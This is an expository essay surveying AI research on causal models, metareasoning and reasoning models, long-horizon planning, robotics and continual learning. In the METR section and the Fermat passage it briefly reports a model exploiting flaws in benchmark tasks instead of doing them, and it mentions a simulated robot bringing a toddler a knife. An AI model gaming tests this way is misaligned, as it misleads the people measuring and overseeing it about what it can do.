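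Richens and Everitt (2024) asked in *Robust agents learn causal world models* what any agent, however it was built, must know to keep making good decisions when conditions change. Their example is a doctor who must judge risks, without experimenting first, in a new ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment.

They measured an agent's "regret", the amount by which its expected result falls short of the best possible one. The changes they considered include forcing a variable to take some value, shifting it, and making such changes with a given probability. They proved that if an agent has zero regret under all of these changes, then for almost all decision problems of the type they studied, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct which variables cause which and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that affects the agent's success. If the regret is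 small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and the error grows in proportion to the regret. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under such changes.

The kidney stone example can illustrate a simplified version of the proof. A program earns a point for correctly predicting whether a random patient's treatment will succeed. You tell it that every patient will get treatment A, but that an accident will make a share q of the treatments fail. It should predict success as long as (1 − q) × P(success|do(A)) is above one half. If it switches to predicting failure when q reaches 40 percent, it is acting as if A's success rate were 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent. If it switches at 36 percent for treatment B, the implied rate is 78 percent. These are the adjusted figures, although the program was only asked to predict success or failure.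 The full proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole network of causes.

This result supports Pearl's view that human-level AI needs a causal model, at least in the sense that its behaviour must reflect one. It does not support the idea that programmers have to build the model in, because it holds however the agent learned. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. A network trained only on the original kidney-stone records therefore cannot be robust in this sense unless it starts with the right assumptions.

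The theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses, though *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends it to decisions that do. It also requires good decisions under a very large set of changes, affecting every variable in the environment. People don't meet that standard. A doctor may know how a drug affects the heart but not how it affects sleep. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to need only part of the causal model. If so, human-level AI would need causal knowledge only about as complete as people's.

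## 2024 to 2026: deciding what to think about

The last of Russell's four entries was managing one's own thinking. He and Eric Wefald had already set out a theory of this in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. The book is about metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations are worth doing before acting. They treated thinking as an action that takes time and helps only if it leads to a better choice.

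### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected value of the action you would choose after it, minus the value of the action you would choose now, minus the cost of the computation. In a simplified version of the notation that De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) use in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, this is

VOC(c) = E[max U(a) after c] − max U(a) now − cost(c)

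where c is the computation and U(a) is the estimated value of action a.

Suppose the best move a game program has found gives it a 60 percent chance of winning. Another move appears to give a 50 percent chance, but the true figure is equally likely to be 90 or 10 percent, and a search would show which. If it is 90 percent, the program switches to that move, and if it is 10 percent, the program keeps the first one. Its expected chance of winning after the search is therefore 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 percent, a gain of 15 percentage points before accounting for the time used. If using that time lowers the chance of winning by 5 points, the program should search, and if it lowers it by 20, the program should move at once.

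A search has no value if its result can't change the choice. If the second move were really worth either 0.55 or 0.45, the program would play the first move anyway.

The ideal rule, as Liu (1999) summarises it in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, is to keep doing the most valuable computation until none has a positive value, then act. No program can follow this rule exactly, because nobody knows what a computation will show before doing it, and estimating its value takes time too. One shortcut is to assume the program will act after at most one more computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* that a program using this shortcut tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision.

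For example, suppose the best move so far is worth 0.6 and a third move looks worth 0.4. A first search will change the third move's estimate to 0.55 or 0.25, with equal odds, so it can't beat 0.6 yet. But if the result is 0.55, a second search will show that the move is really worth 0.9 or 0.2, again with equal odds. Together, the searches have a one in four chance of finding a move that is better by 0.3, which makes them worth 0.075. If each search lowers the payoff by 0.02, the expected loss is only 0.03, because the program needs the second search only half the time. The searches are therefore worth running, but the shortcut would skip both.

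Hay and colleagues also show that it can be right to put more computing time into a decision than the decision is worth. In their example, a move wins either a third or two thirds of the time, and the program runs simulations to find out which. After equal numbers of wins and losses, the two possibilities are as likely as they were at the start. So if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too, however many the program has already run. Only the average computing time has to be worth less than the decision.

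Go programs of that period, the forerunners of AlphaGo, chose which moves to simulate with a rule designed for slot machines, where every trial costs money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the programs simulated bad-looking moves too rarely. The rule also included no criterion for when to stop simulating.

### From prompts to training

An ordinary language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so it can do more computation on a hard question only by writing more. In 2022 researchers found that models solved many more problems when the prompt included examples worked out step by step, or just the words "Let's think step by step". This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, works partly because each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. But people's published solutions, which models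 learn to imitate, usually leave out the wrong turns and the checking.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's results on AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school mathematics students. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. o1 reached 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. Accuracy rose smoothly with more training and with more time to think.

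OpenAI said little about its method, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero.

1. The model receives a problem in mathematics, programming or logic whose answer a computer can check. It writes 16 attempts, each with some reasoning and then an answer.
2. A program scores each attempt on whether the answer is right and whether the layout follows the instructions. Nobody grades the reasoning.
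3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right (ignoring the layout score), each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the attempts with positive numbers become more likely and the others less likely.

Training therefore reinforces any behavior that tends to lead to right answers, including doubting a step, checking it and going back. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. At one point the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one example it stops in the middle of an equation, mentions "an aha moment" and works through the problem again from the beginning.

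R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent when graded on the most common of several answers. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed much of this in the final model, R1, partly by training it on examples of readable reasoning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same exam. Reasoning models have since moved from school competitions to open mathematical problems.

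### New idea or known parts

Most of the parts were familiar. Chain-of-thought prompting was two years old, and reinforcement learning was much older. ARC Prize described o1 as applying "let's think step by step" in training as well as in use. On the day of the announcement, Jason Rute wrote in van Doorn's chat thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024) that the approach was "very reminiscent" of what already worked for programs that prove theorems. Guo and colleagues attribute their success to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. They add that the original model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for the later training to select from.

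One reason to call it a breakthrough is that AIME scores rose from 12 percent with GPT-4o to 74 percent with o1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* names reinforcement learning as the key to this improvement. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes DeepSeek's main innovation as rewarding correct answers instead of teaching the model to follow reasoning examples that people had selected. Other researchers quickly adopted the method.

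This combined known parts, but it was still a new idea, if a fairly small one, by the test of whether a researcher could have done it with only a bigger computer. Someone in 2019 who was told to scale up the existing method would have trained a larger model to predict text and probably ended up with something like GPT-4o.

But the idea would not have worked in 2019, because a model learns nothing from a problem in this training if all 16 attempts fail. If a model has a 15.6 percent chance of solving each problem, at least one attempt in 16 succeeds about 93 percent of the time. If its chance is one in a thousand, at least one succeeds only 1.6 percent of the time, and almost all the computation is wasted. Scaling had to produce a model that sometimes solved hard problems before reinforcement learning could make it solve them regularly.

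### Thirteen ways to add two and three

Russell told getAbstract that machines should direct their thinking so that it is "useful for what they need to do". Reasoning models do this to some extent. AlphaGo could only examine positions, but a reasoning model can divide a problem into cases, try a guess on small numbers, check a result by another method or abandon an approach that isn't working. It chooses among these as it works, much like the person in Russell's example deciding whether to accept a job.

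However, reasoning models often keep working after they have found the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that these models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models to add 2 and 3. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, had the answer after 39 tokens, then wrote another 862 in which it solved the problem 12 more times, including in binary and in Roman numerals.

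The same thing happened on mathematics tests. When a model found the right answer at all, its first solution was right more than 92 percent of the time. On one test, QwQ produced an average of 3.7 solutions for the easier problems and only 3.0 for the harder ones, though it used more tokens in total on the harder ones. The later solutions are less wasteful than they look, because up to 8 percent of the right answers first appeared in one of them, and the model can't identify those problems in advance. Someone who badly needs the right answer might well pay for twice as many tokens to get it, but 13 solutions are unnecessary for a problem as easy as 2 + 3.

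The training helps explain this behaviour. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and did not penalise length. In Russell and Wefald's formula, if computation carries no penalty, it never has a negative value, so a model never does better by stopping. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to favour its own more concise solutions, which cut the tokens it used on 500 competition problems by 48.6 percent without reducing its accuracy.

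De Sabbata and colleagues built the formula into the reward itself:

log P(right answer, with reasoning) − log P(right answer, without it) − γ × tokens

Here γ is the penalty for each token. Suppose it is 0.002. If reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which offsets the penalty for nearly 700 tokens. If it raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the gain is 0.04, which offsets the penalty for about 20. Small models trained this way used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than models trained only on reasoning that had led to right answers, and were generally more accurate. They also saved more tokens on easy questions than on hard ones. This reward is calculated for a whole chain of reasoning after the model has written it, so the model still has to learn to judge beforehand whether another step will help.

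### Letting the model set its own effort

Commercial developers started to deal with overthinking in 2025. That September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) compares the two models on requests from the company's own employees. GPT-5-Codex used 93.7 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the tenth of requests that took the fewest tokens, and spent twice as long as GPT-5 on the tenth that took the most.

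ChatGPT had been using a router, which sends each question to a suitable model and largely fixes the effort at the start. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI upgrades Codex with a new version of GPT 5*, GPT-5-Codex has no router and can adjust how long it spends on a task after it has started. This is closer to what Russell and Wefald had in mind, because the value of more thinking depends on what the model has found so far.

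OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (November 2025) gives the example of a request for the command that lists installed software packages. GPT-5 used about 250 tokens and took ten seconds to answer, while GPT-5.1 used about 50 tokens and took two seconds. OpenAI also reported that in ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 took about half as long as GPT-5 on the quickest tasks and about twice as long on the longest ones.

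These figures show that the models varied their effort more, but not whether they spent it where it helped most. A model that answered a random tenth of requests carelessly would also use very few tokens on its lightest tenth. GPT-5.1's test scores are evidence against that explanation. It scored 94.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 94.6 percent for GPT-5, and did better than GPT-5 at fixing real software faults.

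With Anthropic's earlier Opus models, developers had to set a fixed number of tokens for extended reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* describes how Opus 4.6 instead decides whether to reason and for how long. By Opus 5.5, developers could no longer turn this off, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

People still choose a general level of effort, which for programming tasks also affects how much other work the model does. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends a higher level if the model has skipped a file or failed to run the tests. The setting works much like the price of a token in the formula. A model that manages its own thinking may still need the user to tell it how much a delay or a mistake would matter, because only the user knows.

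### Stopping too soon

Models can also think too little. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines easy questions with hard reasoning tasks. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, got 95 percent of the easy ones right but less than 10 percent of the hard ones. In January 2025 Yue Wang and colleagues found a different version of the problem in reasoning models, which often dropped a promising approach too early and tried another. More than 70 percent of the wrong answers in the study contained at least one correct line of thought. When the researchers made the model less likely to write words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", its scores improved without retraining.

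That June, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles of increasing size. The models reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, up to a certain size. Beyond it, they reasoned less and failed almost completely, although they had tokens left. Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles, which resemble McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals, had no solution. They also pointed out that the full list of moves for the largest versions of another puzzle was too long for the models to write out. Stopping is reasonable when more reasoning can't produce an answer, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't show that a model stopped too early.

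### One budget for a whole exam

People also have to divide their time among several tasks. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models can do something similar by giving them exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each exam stated the points for each problem and set a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could take the problems in any order and skip any they liked. The sensible strategy is to favor problems that earn the most points per token. A problem worth 5 points that takes 1,000 tokens is a better choice than one worth 15 points that takes 10,000.

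The seven models mostly worked through the problems in the order they appeared and reasoned less about the later ones. A problem's point value made almost no difference. On the longest exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than a quarter of the problems. In one set of ten-problem exams, about a third of the models' reasoning went to problems that the same model had failed to solve even when given up to 40,960 tokens for that problem alone.

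Telling the models to plan made most of them spread their tokens over more problems, but it didn't make them favour the more valuable ones. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest problems came first and were worth the least than when the easiest came first and were worth the most. On the 20-problem exams, every model scored lower than when it was given each problem separately with an equal share of the budget. The average difference was five points, though seeing the problems separately may itself have helped.

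A language model has no clock and may be unable to track how much of its budget it has used. That could explain why the models ran out of tokens, but not why they did not use the points, which were in the prompt. Fan and colleagues did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better. For the models they did test, this part of Russell's entry was still open in August 2026.

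Teaching models to decide what to think about may not need another new idea. DeepSeek's training gave the model one problem at a time, so it had nothing to gain by leaving one problem to save tokens for another. Fan and colleagues mention a method from earlier in 2026 that trains models to solve or skip problems under a shared limit, although those models still have to take the problems in a fixed order.

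## 1999 to 2026: long plans and the discovery of new actions

Even a program that decides well what to think about cannot plan a month's work one small action at a time, because the choices multiply with every step, as in Russell's example of muscle commands, and errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and a single failure ruins the plan, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

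LeCun used similar arithmetic in 2023 to argue that a model which writes one token after another is bound to go wrong in a long answer. But the arithmetic assumes that mistakes are never corrected. An agent that makes errors on 1 percent of steps, but notices and corrects nine out of ten of them, fails on only 0.1 percent of steps and completes about 90 percent of its 100-step plans. Long plans therefore depend on checking as well as on getting each step right the first time.

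Planning at several levels reduces the number of choices, but Russell's question was where the levels come from.

### A formal high-level action

Reinforcement learning has had a precise definition of a high-level action since the 1990s. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called it an option. As *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) sets it out, an option has three parts:

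- the set of situations in which it can start
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation while the option is running
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation

An option for standing up could start whenever the robot is sitting or lying down. Its policy would send commands to the joints, and the option would stop once the robot is upright. An earlier version of the paper, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, gives examples ranging from a muscle twitch to travelling to a distant city.

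The value of choosing option o in situation s is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

where k is the number of steps the option takes, the r's are the rewards along the way, s′ is the situation in which it stops, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula is the same whether k is 1 or 10,000, so a program can plan with options much as it plans with single steps. In one of the 1999 experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a building with four rooms. Given options for walking to each doorway, the planning program could work room by room instead of square by square. But the researchers had supplied the doorway options.

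### Looking for options automatically

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an early attempt by Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto to have a program find options itself. The program looked through its past attempts for places that successful attempts had passed through and failed ones had not. In a building, these tend to be doorways. The program then made an option for reaching each one.

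This works if the program can tell when it has returned to the same situation, which is easy on a small grid. It is much harder on a video game screen, where two images are rarely identical and a network has to learn which differences matter. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) still called the video game case an open problem.

A later method, option-critic, adjusted the options and the choice among them together to increase the reward, rather than looking for subgoals. The options tended to shrink to single steps because there was no penalty for choosing again at every step, so researchers added a small one. *Learning Abstract Options* (2018) points out that option-critic had only two levels, too few for a task with parts on very different timescales. It extends the method to any number of levels, though researchers still have to choose the number.

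Researchers also did not agree on what makes an option good. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, lists several aims, including better performance, more varied behaviour, exploration and transfer to other tasks. An option that takes a robot to a remote corner helps it explore but may be useless for anything else. The methods found options for reaching doorways and moving around, but nothing like the levels of planning in a week-long office project.

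### Actions that come with names

Language models got their high-level actions from text. "Fry the onions until golden" is nearly a complete option. It can start when there are chopped onions and a hot pan, and it specifies what to do and when to stop. Recipes, manuals and project plans contain a huge number of such instructions, already arranged in levels. A model asked to organise a conference can list "book a venue" as one step, expand it into comparing prices and checking dates, and then write the first email.

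A language model can name an action that a robot can't carry out. Google's 2022 SayCan system dealt with this by making two estimates for each of a robot's several hundred short skills. A language model estimated how well the skill fitted the request, and a second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. The program multiplied the two estimates and chose the skill with the highest result. When asked to help with a spilled drink, the robot could go and find a sponge. In a test kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills 84 percent of the time and completed 74 percent of the requests. People had chosen the skills and trained the robot to perform them.

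Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools. It added skills to its own library as it played.

1. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to what the player already had, such as making a stone pickaxe.
2. It wrote a short program to do the task, ran it and revised it after errors.
3. A second call to GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete.
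4. If so, Voyager stored the program with a description, so that later programs could call it as a single step.

Voyager found 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier systems. Without the check in the third step, it found 73 percent fewer. The stored programs resemble what Russell wanted. But GPT-4 had been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, including which tools are worth making, and people had supplied basic commands such as mining a block.

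Russell wanted a robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful. Language models learn about such actions from text, so for most existing work AI has bypassed this entry by planning with actions that people already discovered and named. People also mostly use actions that others invented, such as the job interview. But an AI that does the full range of intellectual work would occasionally need to invent new ones. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that AI can do this, since they come without instructions and models have written reusable code for playing them. However, they are much simpler than most settings where a new kind of action would be valuable.

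### Blocks with strange names

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued that language models were retrieving plans they had read instead of making their own. With Karthik Valmeekam and other colleagues, he built a test called PlanBench, which includes block-stacking problems like the one that McCarthy's frame problem began with. A program checks whether each plan is legal and reaches the goal. A second version keeps the same problems but changes the words, so that picking up a block might become "attack" and holding one might become "pain". A planner that uses only the stated rules would do equally well on both versions.

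GPT-4 solved about 35 percent of 600 ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In September 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which uses extra computation while answering to try out and reject plans. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, but only about 24 percent of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. It also often produced plans for problems that had no solution. A conventional planning program solved every solvable problem in a fraction of a second.

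A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave GPT-5 harder problems from a planning competition. It solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words still lowered its score, but much less than it had lowered earlier models' scores. Kambhampati was right about GPT-4, but his criticism is much weaker against models that reason before they answer. Some loss is unsurprising, since Brooks's two colleagues also struggled with a short program once he had removed its meaningful names.

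Kambhampati's own recommendation was to let a language model propose plans and have a reliable program check them.

### How long a task a model can finish

PlanBench counts steps in a toy world. The research group METR (2026) tries to measure the length of real tasks, mostly in software. It pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve equivalent to

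P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is how long the task takes people and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours, and it may finish in ten minutes.

GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes in early 2025, a doubling roughly every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

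In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 50 percent success to be 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent range of 6 to 98 hours. Its horizon at 80 percent success was only 63 minutes. If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the 50 percent horizon would have been about three times the 80 percent one, but it was almost 14 times as long. One possible reason is that the model could do some kinds of task at almost any length and others hardly at all. Another is noise, which commenters on the forum post and, reportedly, some METR staff suspect.

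The tests had few long tasks. According to METR, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the later collection took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating made long horizons even harder to measure in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in some tasks instead of doing them. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and developers have since released stronger models.

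### Eleven days and twenty-four days

Large mathematical projects are better evidence about work that takes people years. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. They used Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. The work took 11 days and, Anthropic reports, produced 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

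The first attempts failed when the agents, after some early progress, lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built partly at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could look at the tree to see which statements still needed a proof and which others depended on them, so it did not have to remember the whole plan.

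Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at predicting their own speed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the fifth morning the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major part, and they finished it that evening.

Lean also removed the problem of compounding errors. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a one in a thousand chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in seven trillion. Checking the proof with Lean is close to what Kambhampati recommended. Most long projects have no equivalent of Lean, and a model may exploit a weaker check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

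The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, though they occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. But the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to do the same work by hand, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

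Axiom Math's staff were more involved in the company's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the initial blueprint that the staff gave the agents, with 108 milestones, drawn from 139 papers and books. The plan changed during the work, which exposed 34 notable departures from the published record. The most serious was in the argument for one major theorem, and the project needed another route that included a new result in group theory.

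A proved theorem is similar to standing up in Russell's example, because later proofs can use it as a single step. In the Fermat project, the agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, so they found useful new steps, but they followed an approach that people had already worked out. Recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic contrasts with the Fermat project, went beyond formalising known proofs and produced new mathematics.

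### Hands

Perception and manipulation, the first two items on Brooks's list, have held up better than most entries. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. On the product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no figures.

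The best-known result comes from two Mercedes-Benz factories, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right compartments for the production line, with 96 percent success. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts there were or how long they took, so the figure could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 2,400 in 2,500. Brackets are also rigid, and picking them up takes much less dexterity than handling shoelaces or chopsticks, which were Brooks's examples.

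Robot dexterity was uneven in the previous version, released in July. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a robot with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but screwed one in in only 36 percent, and sealed a ziplock bag in 40 percent. Google says version 2.5 raised success rates by 30 to 100 percent over its earlier baseline, depending on the task, but even a doubling would bring the 36 percent rate to only 72 percent.

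General language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave them a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a little practice and plan a physical task, but weak evidence that it can handle real objects, because simulators poorly reproduce soft materials, slipping and the feel of a grip, which cause much of the difficulty in real manipulation.

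Knowing the name of an action helps least in robot manipulation. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25 percent of the time when it chose from a list of ready-made movements, and 90 percent of the time on a harder version of the task when it controlled the robot more directly. In another test, described by the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻 in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands after someone told it to use the handles. All four general models in that test did worse at manipulation than a model built for robots.

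Seeing is still a problem too. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models that behaved well in written scenarios often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, though the researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures.

These weaknesses may not last long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent over the next three months. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds of success did not measurably improve in that year but then rose 21-fold, enough to raise a 5 percent chance to just over 50 percent. Most tasks on real robots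 were still unsolved.

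## 2017 to 2026: learning that accumulates

Continual learning means continuing to learn new things after the first training without losing earlier learning. The models that practised with a simulated humanoid kept what they had learned in notes and code, and their weights stayed the same. A person who practises a task usually gets better at it and then no longer needs notes.

People use the term for at least three abilities. The first is adding new skills to a network without damaging its old ones. The second is getting better at a particular job while already in use, as a new employee does over the first few months. The third is building new concepts on existing ones, which is what Russell meant by cumulative learning. Progress on one does not necessarily help with the others. A network that learned a hundred video games in a row and forgot none of them might still be unable to come up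 with a theory.

### Why new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a neural network trains on new data. It happens because many skills depend on the same weights. For example, a network with two inputs and two weights might have the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and after training on it the weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 1). The network outputs 1, which is too low by 2, and training raises each weight by 1 because both affect the error equally. With weights of 2 and 1, the network gets task B right but now outputs 2 on task A. Weights of 1 and 2 would have solved both tasks, but training on B alone does not favour them over 2 and 1.

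The usual remedy is to keep the old data and mix it with the new. This works, but each new task takes more training than the last. If developers retrain on the data for every earlier task each time they add one, 100 tasks of equal size take 5,050 rounds of training instead of 100.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called the lack of methods for continual learning "a key barrier" to artificial general intelligence. The group worked mostly at DeepMind and included Hassabis. Their own method, elastic weight consolidation, in effect attaches each weight to its old value with a spring, and the spring is stiffer if the weight matters more to the old task. While the network learns task B, the training program minimises

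L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the error on task A rises when weight i changes, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one.

In the example, w₂ has no effect on task A because its input there is 0, so its F is 0 and only w₁ has a spring. Training leaves w₁ at 1 and raises w₂ to 2, which solves both tasks. If both weights had equally stiff springs, each would move only part of the way. w₁ might stop at 1.5 and w₂ at 0.5, which would give wrong answers on both tasks, 1.5 on task A and 2 on task B.

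Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on ten Atari games that one network learned in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the network never retained the ability to play more than one game. With the method it learned several, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have done. One likely reason is that F is only an estimate. When the researchers altered the network in ways that, according to F, should not have affected its play, it still played worse.

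In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), Loke, Quadri and colleagues repeated the comparison on images of digits that had been rotated or had their pixels shuffled. They confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, whether or not it remembers the old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this with a long series of easy tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet photograph apart, such as cats and houses. The network got up to 88 percent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it learned about as badly as a network with no hidden layers, even though the tasks had not become harder.

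Part of the explanation is that some units go dormant. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If this happens for every example, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the error, so training doesn't adjust them and the unit may stay dormant permanently. The other units tend to become more alike, which leaves the network with fewer distinct features to use in later learning.

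This can happen even if the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about three million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time. Its own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from.

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training.

1. The program keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes, based on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights.
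2. Every so often, it picks the least useful unit and gives it new random incoming weights. In one experiment this happened about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.
3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb the network's answers.
4. It then leaves the unit alone for a while, since a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise look useless and lose its place at once.

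With this change, networks kept learning throughout the experiments. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well on the photographs, so the problem is probably not fundamental. It is unclear how much the problem affects language models, which were too expensive to test in the same way. Dohare and colleagues found that larger networks lost less of their ability to learn, and that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks.

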